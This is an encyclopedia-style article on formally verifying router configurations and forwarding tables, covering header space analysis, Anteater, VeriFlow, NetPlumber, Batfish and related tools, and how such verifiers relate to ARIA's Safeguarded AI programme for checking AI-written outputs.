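# Formal verification of telecommunications and computer network configurations

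## How networks are configured and what a verifier checks

Formal verification of network configurations uses mathematical models of routers to prove that a network will carry traffic to the places its operator intends and to no others. A router receives packets on one link and sends them out on another, and a large operator runs thousands of routers. Engineers control each router through its configuration, a text that specifies which protocols to run, which routes to accept or prefer, and which packets to drop. The effect of each configuration depends on all the others, so mistakes are easy to make and hard to see. A verifier reads the configurations, often before the operator installs them, and either proves a stated property or returns a case in which the property fails.

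AI safety researchers are also interested in this arrangement because a program that can check an engineer's configuration can also check one written by a language model. The operator then needs to trust the language model less, though how much less depends on the details of routing and on how the verifier models the network.

### How a packet crosses a network

Every packet carries a header with a source address, a destination address, a protocol number and usually two port numbers, which identify the applications at either end. An address in the older and still common version of the internet protocol has 32 bits, written as four numbers from 0 to 255. Operators handle addresses in ranges called prefixes. The prefix 10.2.0.0/24 covers the 256 addresses that share their first 24 bits with 10.2.0.0, from 10.2.0.0 to 10.2.0.255.

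When a packet arrives, the router looks up its destination address in a forwarding table, which lists address prefixes and the next hop for each. If several prefixes match, the router uses the longest, meaning the one that fixes the most bits. Engineers call this longest-prefix matching. For example, if a table has only two entries, 10.2.0.0/24 and 0.0.0.0/0, the second matches every address. A packet for 10.2.0.5 matches both and follows the first, while a packet for any address outside 10.2.0.0/24 follows the second. Each router chooses only the next hop, so the packet's path results from a series of separate lookups and can form a loop.

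A router may also check packets against an access control list, an ordered list of rules that permit or drop packets based on their header fields. Usually the first matching rule applies, so a rule that drops all packets will block web traffic if it comes before the rule permitting that traffic. Forwarding tables and access control lists make up the data plane.

On most networks, the control plane computes the forwarding tables, so nobody writes them by hand. The control plane consists of the protocols and policies that routers use to exchange routes and choose among them. Within a single network, the protocol is often OSPF. Each router sends all the others a description of its own links, including the cost the operator has set for each. Every router therefore has the same map and computes the shortest paths on it.

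Networks exchange routes with each other using a protocol called BGP, which chooses routes by policy as well as distance. A BGP route carries a list of the networks it has passed through and, inside the receiving network, a number called local preference. Routers compare local preference before path length, so an operator can favour a longer route because it is cheaper. *CB-VER* (Zhang, Alberdingk Thijm and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example in which a router can reach a destination through either of two neighbours. The operator sets local preference to 300 on routes from the favoured neighbour and leaves it at the default of 100 everywhere else, so the router picks the favoured neighbour whenever that neighbour offers a route.

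The forwarding tables thus depend on both the configurations and the environment. The environment is everything the operator does not control, namely which links are up and which routes outside networks announce.

### A network of four routers

Four routers, A, B, C and D, form a diamond.

```
          outside BGP neighbour
                   |
                   B
                 /   \
  users ---- A           D --[filter]-- 10.2.0.0/24
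                 \   /
                   C
```

Two paths join A to D, one through B and one through C, and each of the four links carries 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Users behind A send 12 Gbit/s to the servers behind D, which have the addresses 10.2.0.0/24. The routers run OSPF with a cost of 10 on every link, so the two paths have equal cost and A splits the traffic evenly, sending 6 Gbit/s on each. B exchanges BGP routes with a router in an outside network. The filter at D is an access control list that permits web traffic to the servers on port 443 and drops everything else.

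Now suppose an engineer raises the cost of the link A-B from 10 to 20. The path through B now has a cost of 30, while the path through C still has a cost of 20, so A sends all 12 Gbit/s through C, over links that can carry only 10 Gbit/s. Every destination is still reachable, but the links can't carry a sixth of the traffic.

A different fault can occur without any configuration change. The outside neighbour announces a route to 10.2.0.0/25, the lower half of the server addresses, and B accepts it. B's table now has 10.2.0.0/24 pointing to D and 10.2.0.0/25 pointing out of the network. A packet for 10.2.0.5 that reaches B matches both entries, so B uses the one with the longer prefix and sends the packet out of the network. A packet for 10.2.0.200 still goes to D. If B does not pass the new route on to A, the fault affects only the connections that A sends through B, and traffic through C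 is unaffected. An engineer who tested the network the day before the announcement would have found no fault.

### The verification question

A verifier checks whether the specification holds in the model for every packet and every environment considered. The specification, called "intent" in networking, is a precise statement of what the network must or must not do. For the diamond, it might be that every packet from A to port 443 at an address in 10.2.0.0/24 reaches the servers.

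Plain testing cannot cover every packet. The five header fields above total 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ different headers. A tester that sent a billion packets a second would need more than 600 trillion years to try them all for one setting of the forwarding tables. The tests would also have to be repeated for each environment. Four links that can each be up or down give 16 combinations, and the outside neighbour can announce any prefix.

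The model is a mathematical description of what the routers do. According to *Plankton* (2019), which presents one such tool, a configuration verifier combines the configuration files with an abstraction of the control plane and of the forwarding hardware. Zhang and colleagues use a standard form of the control-plane part, which treats one destination prefix at a time and has five components:

- a graph whose nodes V are the routers and whose edges E are the links;
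- a set R of possible routes, with a special value ∞ for "no route";
- an initial route init(v) for each router v;
- for each link from u to v, a function f(u,v) that describes how the configured policies change or drop a route on its way across;
- an operation ⊕ that picks the better of two routes.

Whenever a router v updates, it takes the best of its own initial route and whatever its neighbours have sent. A stable state is a set of route choices x that no router would change, given what its neighbours announce:

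x(v) = init(v) ⊕ the best of f(u,v)(x(u)) over all neighbours u.

For OSPF in the diamond, D starts with cost 0 and the others with ∞, each link adds 10, and ⊕ takes the smaller cost. B and C settle on 10 and A on 20, and these costs no longer change. Zhang and colleagues point out that a network running BGP, by contrast, may have several stable states, with message timing deciding which one it reaches, or none, in which case the routers keep switching. A verifier of configurations therefore has to cover every data plane that the configurations can produce, and *ACORN* (2022), another control-plane verifier, attributes the added difficulty to this. Header space analysis avoids it by taking one set of forwarding tables as given, while Batfish starts from the configurations and computes the tables.

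The simplest way to use such a model is to simulate it by fixing the environment, running the updates and looking at the result. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) has an example in which simulation shows a network working correctly when an outside neighbour announces nothing. This doesn't show what happens when the neighbour does announce something. To check that, a verifier can treat the announcement as an unknown and have a solver look for a value that breaks the property.

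An SMT solver is a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula over numbers and bit strings, or proves that none exist. The verifier writes a formula that describes the routers, leaves the packet and the announcement as variables, and adds the negation of the specification. For the diamond with all links up, the solver could return the destination 10.2.0.5 and the announcement 10.2.0.0/25. This is a counterexample, which is a concrete packet, failure or announcement that violates the specification. An engineer can trace it by hand. If the engineer then adds a rule at B that rejects outside announcements for 10.2.0.0/24 or any part of it, the formula has no solution, so the property holds for every packet and every announcement in the model.

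Other verifiers represent sets of packets as binary decision diagrams. A binary decision diagram is a compact graph of a Boolean function. Each node tests one header bit and has one arrow for 0 and another for 1, and identical parts of the graph are merged. The set of packets with a destination in 10.2.0.0/24 contains 2⁸⁰ packets, counting every combination of the remaining header bits, but its diagram needs only 24 test nodes because membership depends on 24 bits. Programs can intersect and compare such sets without listing individual packets. Some sets have no small diagram, and the order in which a diagram tests the bits can greatly affect its size.

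A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when the property fails somewhere in the model. A sound verifier can still raise false alarms. For example, *ACORN* deliberately leaves some route choices open, which simplifies the model but lets it behave in ways the real network cannot. It will not miss a violation in any stable state, but it may report violations that cannot happen in the real network.

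Soundness also depends on assumptions. Zhang and colleagues proved their method sound for networks that can delay, lose, duplicate or reorder messages, provided that no router or link fails permanently, and they treat link failures separately. A sound verifier can still be wrong about the real network, because soundness concerns only the model. Fidelity is how closely the model matches what real routers do, and a proof inside the model cannot establish it.

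### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

In May 2024, David Dalrymple and co-authors proposed a general scheme for AI safety called "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides an auditable proof certificate that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Network verification already has close counterparts to all three.

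| Part of the framework | In a network | In the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Protocols, forwarding rules and the environments considered | Four routers, four 10 Gbit/s links, any announcement to B |
| Safety specification | Where packets must and must not go, and how much a link may carry | Web traffic from A reaches 10.2.0.0/24; no link exceeds 10 Gbit/s |
| Verifier | A program that searches the model for violations | Finds the announcement 10.2.0.0/25, or proves that none does harm |

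In this reading, the AI's output is a configuration or a change to one, such as a new cost for A-B or a new import rule at B.

Network verification fits *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a research plan for a British funding agency, least closely on certificates. The plan adopts the older idea that an algorithm should return enough information with its answer for a very simple second program to check it. An untrusted AI can then do the hard search. Counterexamples meet this standard easily. A verdict that no violation exists is harder to confirm because it depends on the solver having searched correctly. Some SMT solvers can write out their reasoning as a proof, and Dalrymple includes two formats for this, Alethe and LFSC, in his list of certificates. Zhang and colleagues instead proved their algorithm sound in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. That proof doesn't have to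 be repeated for each run, but each run still relies on the solver's answers about individual routers and links.

Dalrymple's specifications are also more ambitious than most in networking. A typical one bounds the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Network verifiers usually check whether a property holds across a stated set of environments, without calculating probabilities.

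On the other hand, one part of the problem is easier for computer networks. The research plan covers two ways of using a verifier. It can certify a trained neural network in advance, for all the situations the neural network may face, or it can check the neural network's decisions one at a time while it runs, with a backup policy for when a check fails. The second is the natural choice for router configurations, and it requires no proof about the language model that wrote them. A configuration is a finite text that the verifier can examine before installation, and if the check fails, the computer network can often keep its current configuration.

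### ARIA's proposal for telecommunications

The funding agency was ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Dalrymple was the first director of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In his plan, he promised a demonstration in at least one narrow domain and gave four examples: electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials, and "5G beamforming/subchannel allocation" for mobile networks. Beamforming uses many antennas together to concentrate a signal towards one phone, and a subchannel is a slice of the frequency band. Allocation means deciding, moment by moment, which phone gets which beam and slice.

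In a longer list in the same plan, the aim of that allocation is to reduce the energy transmitters use. The list also includes managing the capacity of backhaul links, which connect radio masts to the rest of the network, and planning long-term network expansion. It does not include router configuration. The closest item is backhaul management, because fitting 12 Gbit/s onto 10 Gbit/s links is a problem of that kind. Radio allocation needs a different world model, which represents interference between transmitters.

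Dalrymple's criteria for a good first domain do suit routing, though. He wanted problems that experts already understand in principle, that are hard because they have many interacting parts, and that range in size from trivial to impractical. He also wanted existing controllers to provide a baseline, and unreliability to be the obstacle to automation. Routing protocols are public standards, and routing problems range from the trivial diamond to networks of many thousands of routers.

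ARIA's call for applications projects (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams, with a second phase of £8.4 million to follow about a year later. The archived summary on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists telecommunication networks as one of three example domains. Nine teams received funding, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

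At least one telecommunications company has had ARIA's support. The Bayes Centre, a data science and AI hub at the University of Edinburgh, reports that the spin-out company Net AI used "ARIA-backed work" to build synthetic network data and realistic test environments. Operators can use these to test an AI's energy-saving decisions before applying them to live mobile networks. The centre does not name the ARIA programme, but it is probably Safeguarded AI, because the subject closely matches the first item on Dalrymple's telecommunications list. A test environment falls short of the original plan because it gives evidence only about the cases someone tries, whereas a verifier would cover every case in the model.

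The programme's plans have since changed. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part of the programme because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that part went to tools for modelling and proof. His leading idea for a first demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. That is closer to networking than most of the original list, but a proof of this kind concerns the firewall's software, not whether the rules in a filter like D's are the right ones.

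ARIA then announced on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it would move the applications work to cybersecurity and would not run the planned second phase for cyber-physical uses, which had included mobile networks. First-phase projects could run to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann, previously the programme's technical specialist, became director, and Dalrymple became technical advisor. ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, and its current open call is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

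Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, still includes telecommunications among the domains the programme would like to enter as its tools mature. An appendix lists "telecommunications network optimisation" without further detail. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another applications call that year.

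## Checking forwarding tables with header space analysis and later methods

A verifier that takes the forwarding tables and access control lists as given only has to work out where they send each packet. In *Header Space Analysis* (2012), Kazemian, Varghese and McKeown described a way to do this for any protocol. They treat a header as a string of L bits and ignore what the bits mean. Each header is then a point in the space {0,1}ᴸ, and a group of packets is a region of that space.

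### Sets of headers

A wildcard expression describes a region of header space as a string of L symbols, each of which is 0, 1 or x, where x stands for either bit. With four-bit headers, 10xx covers 1000, 1001, 1010 and 1011. An address prefix is an expression whose x's all come at the end. Some regions need a union of several expressions. For example, no single expression covers exactly the headers in 11xx and 00xx.

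The method needs three more operations on these sets:

- The intersection compares two expressions position by position. Equal symbols stay, an x gives way to the other symbol, and a 0 against a 1 makes the whole intersection empty. So 10xx ∩ x01x = 101x, while 10xx ∩ 11xx is empty.
- The complement has one expression for each fixed bit, with that bit flipped and x everywhere else. The complement of 101x is 0xxx ∪ x1xx ∪ xx0x.
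- The difference A − B is the intersection of A with the complement of B.

In a four-bit version of the diamond network, B forwards 10xx to D and drops everything else, and D's filter drops 101x. The packets that pass both routers are 10xx − 101x. The verifier computes this set by intersecting 10xx with each part of the complement of 101x. The intersections with 0xxx and x1xx are empty, and the intersection with xx0x is 100x. The servers can therefore receive only 1000 and 1001 through B.

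### Following packets through a network

Each router has a transfer function T. It takes a packet's header h and the port p where the packet arrives, and returns a set containing the header and output port of each packet the router sends out. T(h, p) is empty if the router drops the packet and has several members if the router copies it to several links. Firewalls and address translators have transfer functions too.

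The network function Ψ combines the functions of all the routers, so Ψ(h, p) applies the T of the router with port p. The topology function Γ takes a packet at one end of a link and returns it unchanged at the other end, or returns nothing if the port has no link. Ψ(Γ(·)) therefore moves a packet across one link and through the next router, and applying it k times moves the packet k hops.

To find what the users behind A can send to the servers, the verifier starts with xxxx, the region of all headers, at the port where the users connect. Suppose A forwards everything to B. The region then shrinks as it crosses the network:

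```
leaves A towards B:            xxxx
leaves B towards D:            10xx
leaves D towards the servers:  10xx − 101x = 100x
```

In the full diamond, the verifier would do the same for the path through C and take the union of the results. If the union is empty, the two ends can't communicate.

Routers sometimes rewrite headers, so packets may arrive with different headers from the ones users sent. Suppose A changes 00xx to 10xx and leaves all other headers alone. The servers still receive 100x, but some of those packets started out as 000x. The verifier recovers the original headers with the range inverse, which runs each transfer function backwards and returns every input that could have produced a given output. Starting from 100x at the servers, it gets 100x at B and then 000x ∪ 100x at A, which simplifies to x00x, so users can reach the servers with four different headers.

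### Finding loops and leaks

To find loops, the verifier injects an all-x test packet at each port in turn and follows it. It reports a loop when part of the packet returns to the port where it started. If the packet returns to another port on its path, the verifier drops that branch, because it will find the same loop when it starts from that port.

A forwarding loop may end on its own because routers can change packet headers along the way. To check, the verifier takes the region of headers that returns, h_ret, and uses the range inverse to find h_orig, the part of the test packet that produced it. If the two don't overlap, the loop ends after one round. If h_ret lies entirely inside h_orig, the packets circulate forever. Otherwise, the verifier keeps only the overlap and repeats the test. The region shrinks each time, so the process must end.

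For example, suppose B sends 11xx back to A instead of dropping it, and A still sends everything to B. A test packet injected at A's port facing B returns as 11xx, and the headers that produced this result were also 11xx, so the loop is infinite. Real internet packets carry a counter that each router reduces by one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. An analyst can leave the counter out of the model to find loops that would be infinite without it.

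The same operations can check isolation. A slice is a set of headers and ports that the operator reserves for one group of users, such as one of two healthcare companies on a shared network. The verifier first intersects the slices at every port to confirm that they don't overlap. It then applies a slice's forwarding rules to all its packets and checks whether any output falls inside another slice. If one company has 00xx and the other has 10xx, the slices are disjoint, but A's rewriting rule turns the first company's packets into the second's. Checking one step from every port is enough, because any leak must happen at some router.

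In tests by Kazemian and colleagues with 500 existing slices, each made of 50 wildcard expressions, checking a new slice took 4.7 seconds and checking a new rewriting rule took 0.26 seconds.

### The Stanford experiment

Kazemian and colleagues tried the method on Stanford University's backbone, which had 16 routers, 10 switches, more than 757,000 forwarding entries and 1,500 access control rules. On a laptop, their program, Hassel, took 151 seconds to build the model and another 560 seconds to test for loops from 30 ports, so the published figure of under ten minutes covers only the loop test.

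The test found 12 infinite loop paths, affecting packets to 10 addresses. The loops ran between virtual LANs, which are groups of switch ports that behave as separate networks. Each virtual LAN ran a protocol that prevents loops inside it, but a packet could pass from one virtual LAN to another and back. The model did not include the entries that switches learn from passing traffic. Those entries can hide such a loop until they expire, so an engineer watching the live network could easily have missed it.

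Reachability checks took 13 seconds on average. One, from the student dormitories to the computer science department, confirmed every security restriction the administrator described in the configuration file's comments. The researchers also simulated a typo that made a rule for discarding packets to unused campus addresses cover too small a range. Hassel found the resulting loop between Stanford and its internet provider and showed which forwarding rule the looping packets matched.

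The 757,000 entries were an easier test than they might appear, because most were redundant. Four routers held 733,000 of them, with a separate entry for each internet address range they had a route to, all with the same output port. Compression reduced the total to about 4,200.

### Why the number of wildcards can explode

Subtracting one set of packets from another can split the result into many pieces. Removing a single 32-bit address from the set of all addresses leaves 32 wildcard expressions, one for each bit in which another address could differ. Removing a second address intersects each of those with up to 32 more, for as many as 1,024. Longest-prefix matching constantly requires such subtractions, because a packet that matches several prefixes follows only the longest. Filters can multiply the number of pieces, giving as many as D × S if some routers forward on D different destinations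 and others filter on S different sources.

Varghese (2020), in *It's the equivalence classes, stupid*, recalls that the first version of the tool was very slow for this reason. The solution was to store each region as a difference, A − B, and postpone the subtraction. The tool can then apply a later rule C without expanding the difference, because (A − B) ∩ C = (A ∩ C) − (B ∩ C). Without this change, the Stanford tests took more than 400 times as long.

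In the worst case, a region of R₁ expressions that reaches a router with R₂ rules still produces R₁ × R₂ expressions. Kazemian and colleagues assume that in practice each expression matches only a few of the rules, because networks are built to carry packets, not divide them. Under that assumption, the running time grows with dR², where d is the largest number of hops and R is the largest number of rules in one router.

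### Anteater and SAT solvers

A slightly older tool avoids computing these regions altogether. Mai, Khurshid and colleagues (2011), in *Debugging the Data Plane with Anteater*, turned the question into a formula for a SAT solver, a simpler relative of the SMT solver whose variables can only be true or false. For each link from u to v, a formula P(u,v) states which packets u sends to v. A packet can then get from v to the target t in i hops if it satisfies

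r(v, i) = the OR, over all neighbours u, of P(v,u) AND r(u, i−1),

where r(t, 0) is true and r(v, 0) is false for every other router. In the four-bit example, the formula for B says that the header starts with 10 and does not start with 101. The solver might return 1000.

Anteater produced 28 alerts on a university network with 178 routers. Mai and colleagues count 23 of them as bugs and five as false positives. Nine of the bugs were forwarding loops left over from an upgrade, and at least one had been there for more than a month. The other 14 were rules that operators had written on purpose but no longer needed, so they were not urgent.

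Header space analysis returns every header that violates a property, whereas a SAT solver returns one example per run. Mai and colleagues, whose tool Anteater uses a SAT solver, had to filter out each violation and run the solver again, 19 times in total. Anteater was also slow, taking about half an hour to check a synthetic 384-node network for loops.

Forwarding tables are worth checking even when the configurations are correct, because router software has bugs of its own. In their study, 67 of 78 bugs sampled from the records of Quagga, an open-source router, could have affected the forwarding tables, and a verifier that reads only configurations would not detect those bugs.

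### Checking every change as it happens

A check that takes minutes is fast enough for an occasional audit but too slow to run on each change before it takes effect. Two tools from 2013 cut the time to under a millisecond for most changes by rechecking only the affected packets. Both suit software-defined networks, in which a central program called the controller writes the forwarding rules. A verifier between the controller and the switches can examine each rule and block it if necessary.

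*VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) divides packets into equivalence classes. Every device in the network treats all packets in a class identically, so the verifier needs to check only one packet per class. Suppose a network has a rule for 11.1.0.0/16 and the controller adds one for 11.0.0.0/8. VeriFlow looks up the overlapping rules in a tree and splits the new range into three classes: the addresses below 11.1.0.0/16, those inside it and those above it. It then builds a graph of where each class goes and searches the graph for loops and dead ends. It doesn't need to recheck packets outside the new range because their paths haven't changed.

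*Real Time Network Policy Checking using Header Space Analysis* (Kazemian, Chang and colleagues, 2013) presents NetPlumber, a tool that builds a graph whose nodes are the forwarding rules. An edge joins two rules if packets that leave the first can match the second, and NetPlumber stores the region of headers that flows along each edge. When a rule changes, NetPlumber needs to recompute only the flows that depend on it. It also handles rewritten headers, which the VeriFlow prototype did not.

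| Tool and test network | Forwarding entries or rules | Average time per rule change | Average time per link change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFlow, 172 simulated routers | 5 million BGP entries at the start | 0.38 ms | 1.15 s |
| NetPlumber, Google's wide-area network | 143,000 | 0.28 ms | 1.51 s |
| NetPlumber, Stanford | 757,000 | 0.20 ms | 3.02 s |
| NetPlumber, Internet2 (a US research network) | 100,000 | 0.53 ms | 4.76 s |

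The NetPlumber times are for packets from a single starting point. When the researchers checked that all 52 edge switches in Google's network could reach each other, the average time rose to 5.74 ms, although the median was 0.77 ms. Default routes caused most of the difference, since they affect so many packets that checking a change to one takes about a second.

Link changes are slow to check for the same reason. In the VeriFlow tests, 94.5% of rule changes affected a single class, but most link failures affected more than 1,000. No verifier can block a link failure. For other large changes, Khurshid and colleagues suggest installing the rules immediately and checking them in parallel, so a bad rule can take effect before the check finds it.

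The Google test also showed why intermediate states need checking. Kazemian and colleagues took two snapshots made six weeks apart and applied the differences between them in two orders. Every data centre remained reachable throughout when they added the new rules before deleting the old ones, but some connections failed partway when they deleted first, though the final state was correct. They didn't know which order Google had used.

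### Packet equivalence classes

VeriFlow sometimes creates more classes than it needs. In the example above, the lowest and highest ranges may follow the same rule everywhere and could then form one class. Hongkun Yang and Simon Lam solved this in 2013 with atomic predicates. The UT Austin Networking Research Laboratory's *Atomic Predicates for Network Verification* defines these as the smallest set of non-empty, non-overlapping classes that together cover all packets and from which the set of packets accepted by any filter in the network can be formed as a union.

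The four-bit example has two filters. B accepts 10xx, and D accepts everything except 101x. They produce three classes:

1. 100x, which both accept;
2. 101x, which only B accepts;
3. 0xxx ∪ 11xx, which only D accepts.

B's filter becomes the set {1, 2} and D's becomes {1, 3}. Their intersection is {1}, so packets in class 1 get through. Once the verifier has computed the classes, it can answer every reachability question by taking intersections and unions of small sets of integers, without processing the headers again.

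Computing the classes can still take time exponential in the number of header bits. According to Varghese, this rarely happens because operators do not write arbitrary rules. For example, a distant internet provider treats all of a university's addresses alike, and only routers near the campus distinguish between departments. The Austin laboratory reports that Google re-implemented the method for its virtual private clouds. Yang and Lam later extended the method to networks that rewrite headers.

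Other researchers worked on keeping such classes up to date. *Delta-net* (Horn, Kheradmand and Prasad, 2017) uses disjoint units called atoms and is designed to detect violations within milliseconds, without false alarms. *APKeep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) handles both forwarding tables and access control lists in real time. It merges classes when a change means they are treated identically again, so their number doesn't grow with every update.

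Many of these verifiers store sets of packets as binary decision diagrams. The diagrams avoid one cause of the wildcard explosion, because a program can form a set's complement by swapping the diagram's final "yes" and "no" results. Brown, Fogel and Halperin (2023) also found them highly versatile in Batfish. *ddNF* (Bjørner, Juniwal and colleagues, 2016) presents a different structure, designed for Microsoft's data centres, that was faster than the diagrams in experiments, although it is exponentially worse in the worst case.

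### Update storms and recent verifiers

When a major link fails or recovers, routers may change very many rules in a short time. Guo, Chen and colleagues call this an update storm in *Flash*, and found that earlier verifiers could not keep up with storms in large networks. Flash removes much of the repeated work, but it still relies on equivalence classes for the whole network. If one router starts to treat 1000 and 1001 differently, the class 100x must split on every link where it appears, including links whose traffic hasn't changed.

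*EPVerifier* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by storing a separate set of packets for each link. A rule change at B then alters only the sets on B's outgoing links. The verifier does more work when it later searches for loops, but it is faster overall for large storms. In one test, the researchers inserted a million rules, checked for loops and deleted the rules again. On five networks with 23 to 315 routers, this took EPVerifier 12 to 26 seconds and Flash 34 to 801 seconds. APKeep took between 38 minutes and four hours, but the researchers tested their own implementation of it because they could not find a public one. With storms of only 10,000 rules on two smaller networks, EPVerifier and Flash were about equally fast.

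EPVerifier was also faster than Flash on 50 storms in a commercial data centre backbone with hundreds of switches.

In *NDD*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a 100-fold speedup from replacing ordinary binary decision diagrams, in which each node tests one bit, with diagrams in which each node represents a whole header field, such as the destination address. NDD is designed as a direct replacement, so it might also speed up EPVerifier, which uses ordinary diagrams. The EPVerifier and NDD results can't be ranked against each other, because the first compares complete verifiers and the second compares ways of storing sets.

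In *Scaling Data Plane Verification via Parallelization*, Wen, Abhashkumar and colleagues argue that existing methods fail on networks as large as ByteDance's, and they propose dividing the work to run in parallel.

### Snapshots and devices with memory

All these methods depend on an accurate copy of the forwarding tables. In a conventional network, a program has to collect the tables from one router after another, and some may change in the meantime. The combined snapshot may then describe a state that the network was never in. Mai and colleagues warn that this can produce false alarms and hide real faults, although they found it a minor problem on their campus because collection was quick. Periodic snapshots also miss any fault that appears and disappears between them. Software-defined networks have an advantage because the controller already has a record of the rules it has sent.

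Even a perfect snapshot covers only one environment, so a check of the diamond network could not have predicted the fault that the outside announcement caused. These checks also do not normally consider capacity, so they would miss the overloaded path through C.

Devices with memory are harder to model. Many firewalls admit a packet from outside only if someone inside has recently sent a packet to that packet's source address. The decision depends on earlier traffic, but the transfer function T(h, p) takes only a header and a port. For an address translator, the verifier can replace the unknown port number with x's to allow for every possible assignment, but this includes packets that the real device would never produce. Kazemian and colleagues write that NetPlumber cannot model devices whose state changes with traffic unless its definition of a flow is extended to include that state. More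 than a decade later, according to Zhao and colleagues, verifiers for such networks could still work only offline.

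## Checking router configurations before they are deployed

A data-plane verifier can only check forwarding tables that already exist, and most routers compute their tables after an engineer installs a new configuration. To catch a mistake earlier, a verifier must predict the routers' behavior from the configuration text. Batfish simulates the routing protocols in a fixed environment and checks the resulting tables. Minesweeper uses Batfish's parser but describes all the network's stable states in one logical formula, then uses a solver to search for one that violates a requirement.

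### From text to forwarding tables

*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (Fogel, Fung and colleagues, 2015) introduced Batfish. Earlier configuration checkers looked for particular mistakes, such as a BGP session set up on only one of the two routers, and could not compute where packets would go. Batfish extracts from the configurations everything that affects forwarding.

It first parses each file and translates it into a common format, since router makers use different languages for the same settings. In the original version, this format was a set of facts in Datalog, a logic programming language that derives everything that follows from given facts and rules. The diamond network would produce facts like these:

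```
OspfCost(A, link_to_B, 10)
OspfCost(B, link_to_D, 10)
```

Next, Batfish adds the environment, also as facts, and applies general rules for each protocol. One OSPF rule gives A a route through B whose cost is the cost of A's link to B plus the cost of B's best route. Another picks the lowest-cost route. A's routes depend on B's and B's on A's, so Batfish applies the rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts. The result, called a fixed point, is a stable state of the network. Batfish then turns the chosen routes into forwarding entries.

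Batfish then checks the tables against a property. If the property fails, Batfish returns a packet and a starting router, and traces the packet to show which routes and filter rules it matched and where each route came from.

Batfish can find some faults without a specification from the operator. One built-in check, multipath consistency, requires that if a router splits traffic over several paths, either all of them deliver a given packet or all of them drop it. In an example Fogel and colleagues based on a real university network, a router had two equally preferred routes to a private network, one through a router connected to that network and the other through a router that discarded all packets for it. Some connections would fail and then work on a second attempt, so users could easily overlook the fault. The researchers found many violations of this and two similar properties in two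 university networks. The operators confirmed most of them as errors and fixed several within a day.

### Why Batfish dropped Datalog

The pipeline still has these stages, but its developers have rewritten most of the code. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel et al., 2023) describes Datalog as good for a prototype but unsuitable for production. Some routing policies use arithmetic and pattern matching, which are awkward or impossible to express in Datalog. The language also gives the programmer no control over the order of computation. BGP's choices depend on OSPF's, so a simulator should finish OSPF first, but the Datalog engine might compute BGP routes from unfinished OSPF routes and then have to redo them. The engine also kept every intermediate route in memory, including those that routers had already rejected.

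The order in which a simulator updates routers can decide whether the simulation ends. Suppose two border routers both receive a route to 10.0.0.0/8 from outside, and each prefers to send this traffic through the other. If the simulator updates them in lockstep, each advertises its outside route to the other and both accept. Neither now uses its own outside route, so both withdraw their advertisements. Each then falls back on its outside route and advertises it again, and the cycle repeats forever. Real routers are unlikely to stay in lockstep, and the network settles once one of them acts before the other.

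Batfish now runs the simulation in ordinary Java code. For each protocol, it gives neighbouring routers different colours and lets only one colour exchange routes at a time. It also records when each route arrived, because real routers use arrival time to break ties. The simulation therefore gives the same answer on every run, and Batfish reports when routing does not converge. However, the two border routers have two possible stable states, and the simulation shows only one of them because its answer never varies.

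Batfish's developers replaced a Datalog engine and an SMT solver with binary decision diagrams for checking the finished forwarding tables. Like header space analysis, Batfish follows sets of packets from router to router, but it stores each set as a diagram. The diagrams need 261 variables for any network, and the 11 real networks in the study needed at most six more. The variables for destination address bits come first because filters and forwarding tables test those bits most often.

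This design also works for many devices that keep a record of earlier traffic. To check whether a reply can return through a firewall, Batfish first traces all the outgoing packets to find which connections the firewall could have recorded. It then traces the replies back and lets them through where they match one of those connections.

Brown and colleagues could compare the old and new versions on only one network, a campus with 75 devices, because the old code could not read the configurations of the other ten. There, computing the data plane became 1,500 times faster, verification 12 times faster and parsing 37% faster. They also measured the new version on all 11 networks, using a laptop, and four of the results are below.

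| Network | Devices | Parsing | Computing the data plane | Building the packet graph | One destination query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 75 | 11.1 s | 6.1 s | 4.1 s | 1.3 ms |
| Backbone | 244 | 13.5 s | 11.9 s | 1.4 s | 16.5 ms |
| Data centre | 268 | 12.7 s | 4.2 s | 1.7 s | 2.2 ms |
| Data centre | 2,735 | 71.6 s | 200.6 s | 19.0 s | 52.7 ms |

The largest network has nearly 16 million routes, and a full analysis with 100 queries takes about five minutes. The backbone took almost three times as long to simulate as the slightly larger data centre, probably because data centres tend to have simpler routing policies.

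The developers also changed how Batfish explains violations. The SMT solver used to return any packet that violated the property, sometimes with a source address that could not occur in the network. Batfish now shows a likely packet where possible, along with a packet that gets through, for comparison. If the two differ only in their source port, the engineer knows to check how the configuration handles source ports.

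Brown and colleagues describe an engineer who expected to edit two border routers to change how a network connected to its internet provider. After several rounds of checks with Batfish, the engineer found that ten devices needed changes.

Each simulation still covers only one environment, so Batfish finds the fault in the diamond only if the engineer thinks to include an outside announcement of 10.2.0.0/25 at B.

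### Stable paths

Minesweeper covers all environments at once by describing only the states in which the exchange of messages can end. It relies on the stable paths problem, which Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong formulated in 2002 as a model of BGP. Each router v has a ranked list of acceptable paths to a destination. If every neighbour u has chosen a path π(u), the paths available to v are those on its list that consist of a step to some u followed by π(u). The choices are stable if every router has the highest-ranked path available to it. The stable state in the first section's equation is the same idea, with routes in place of paths.

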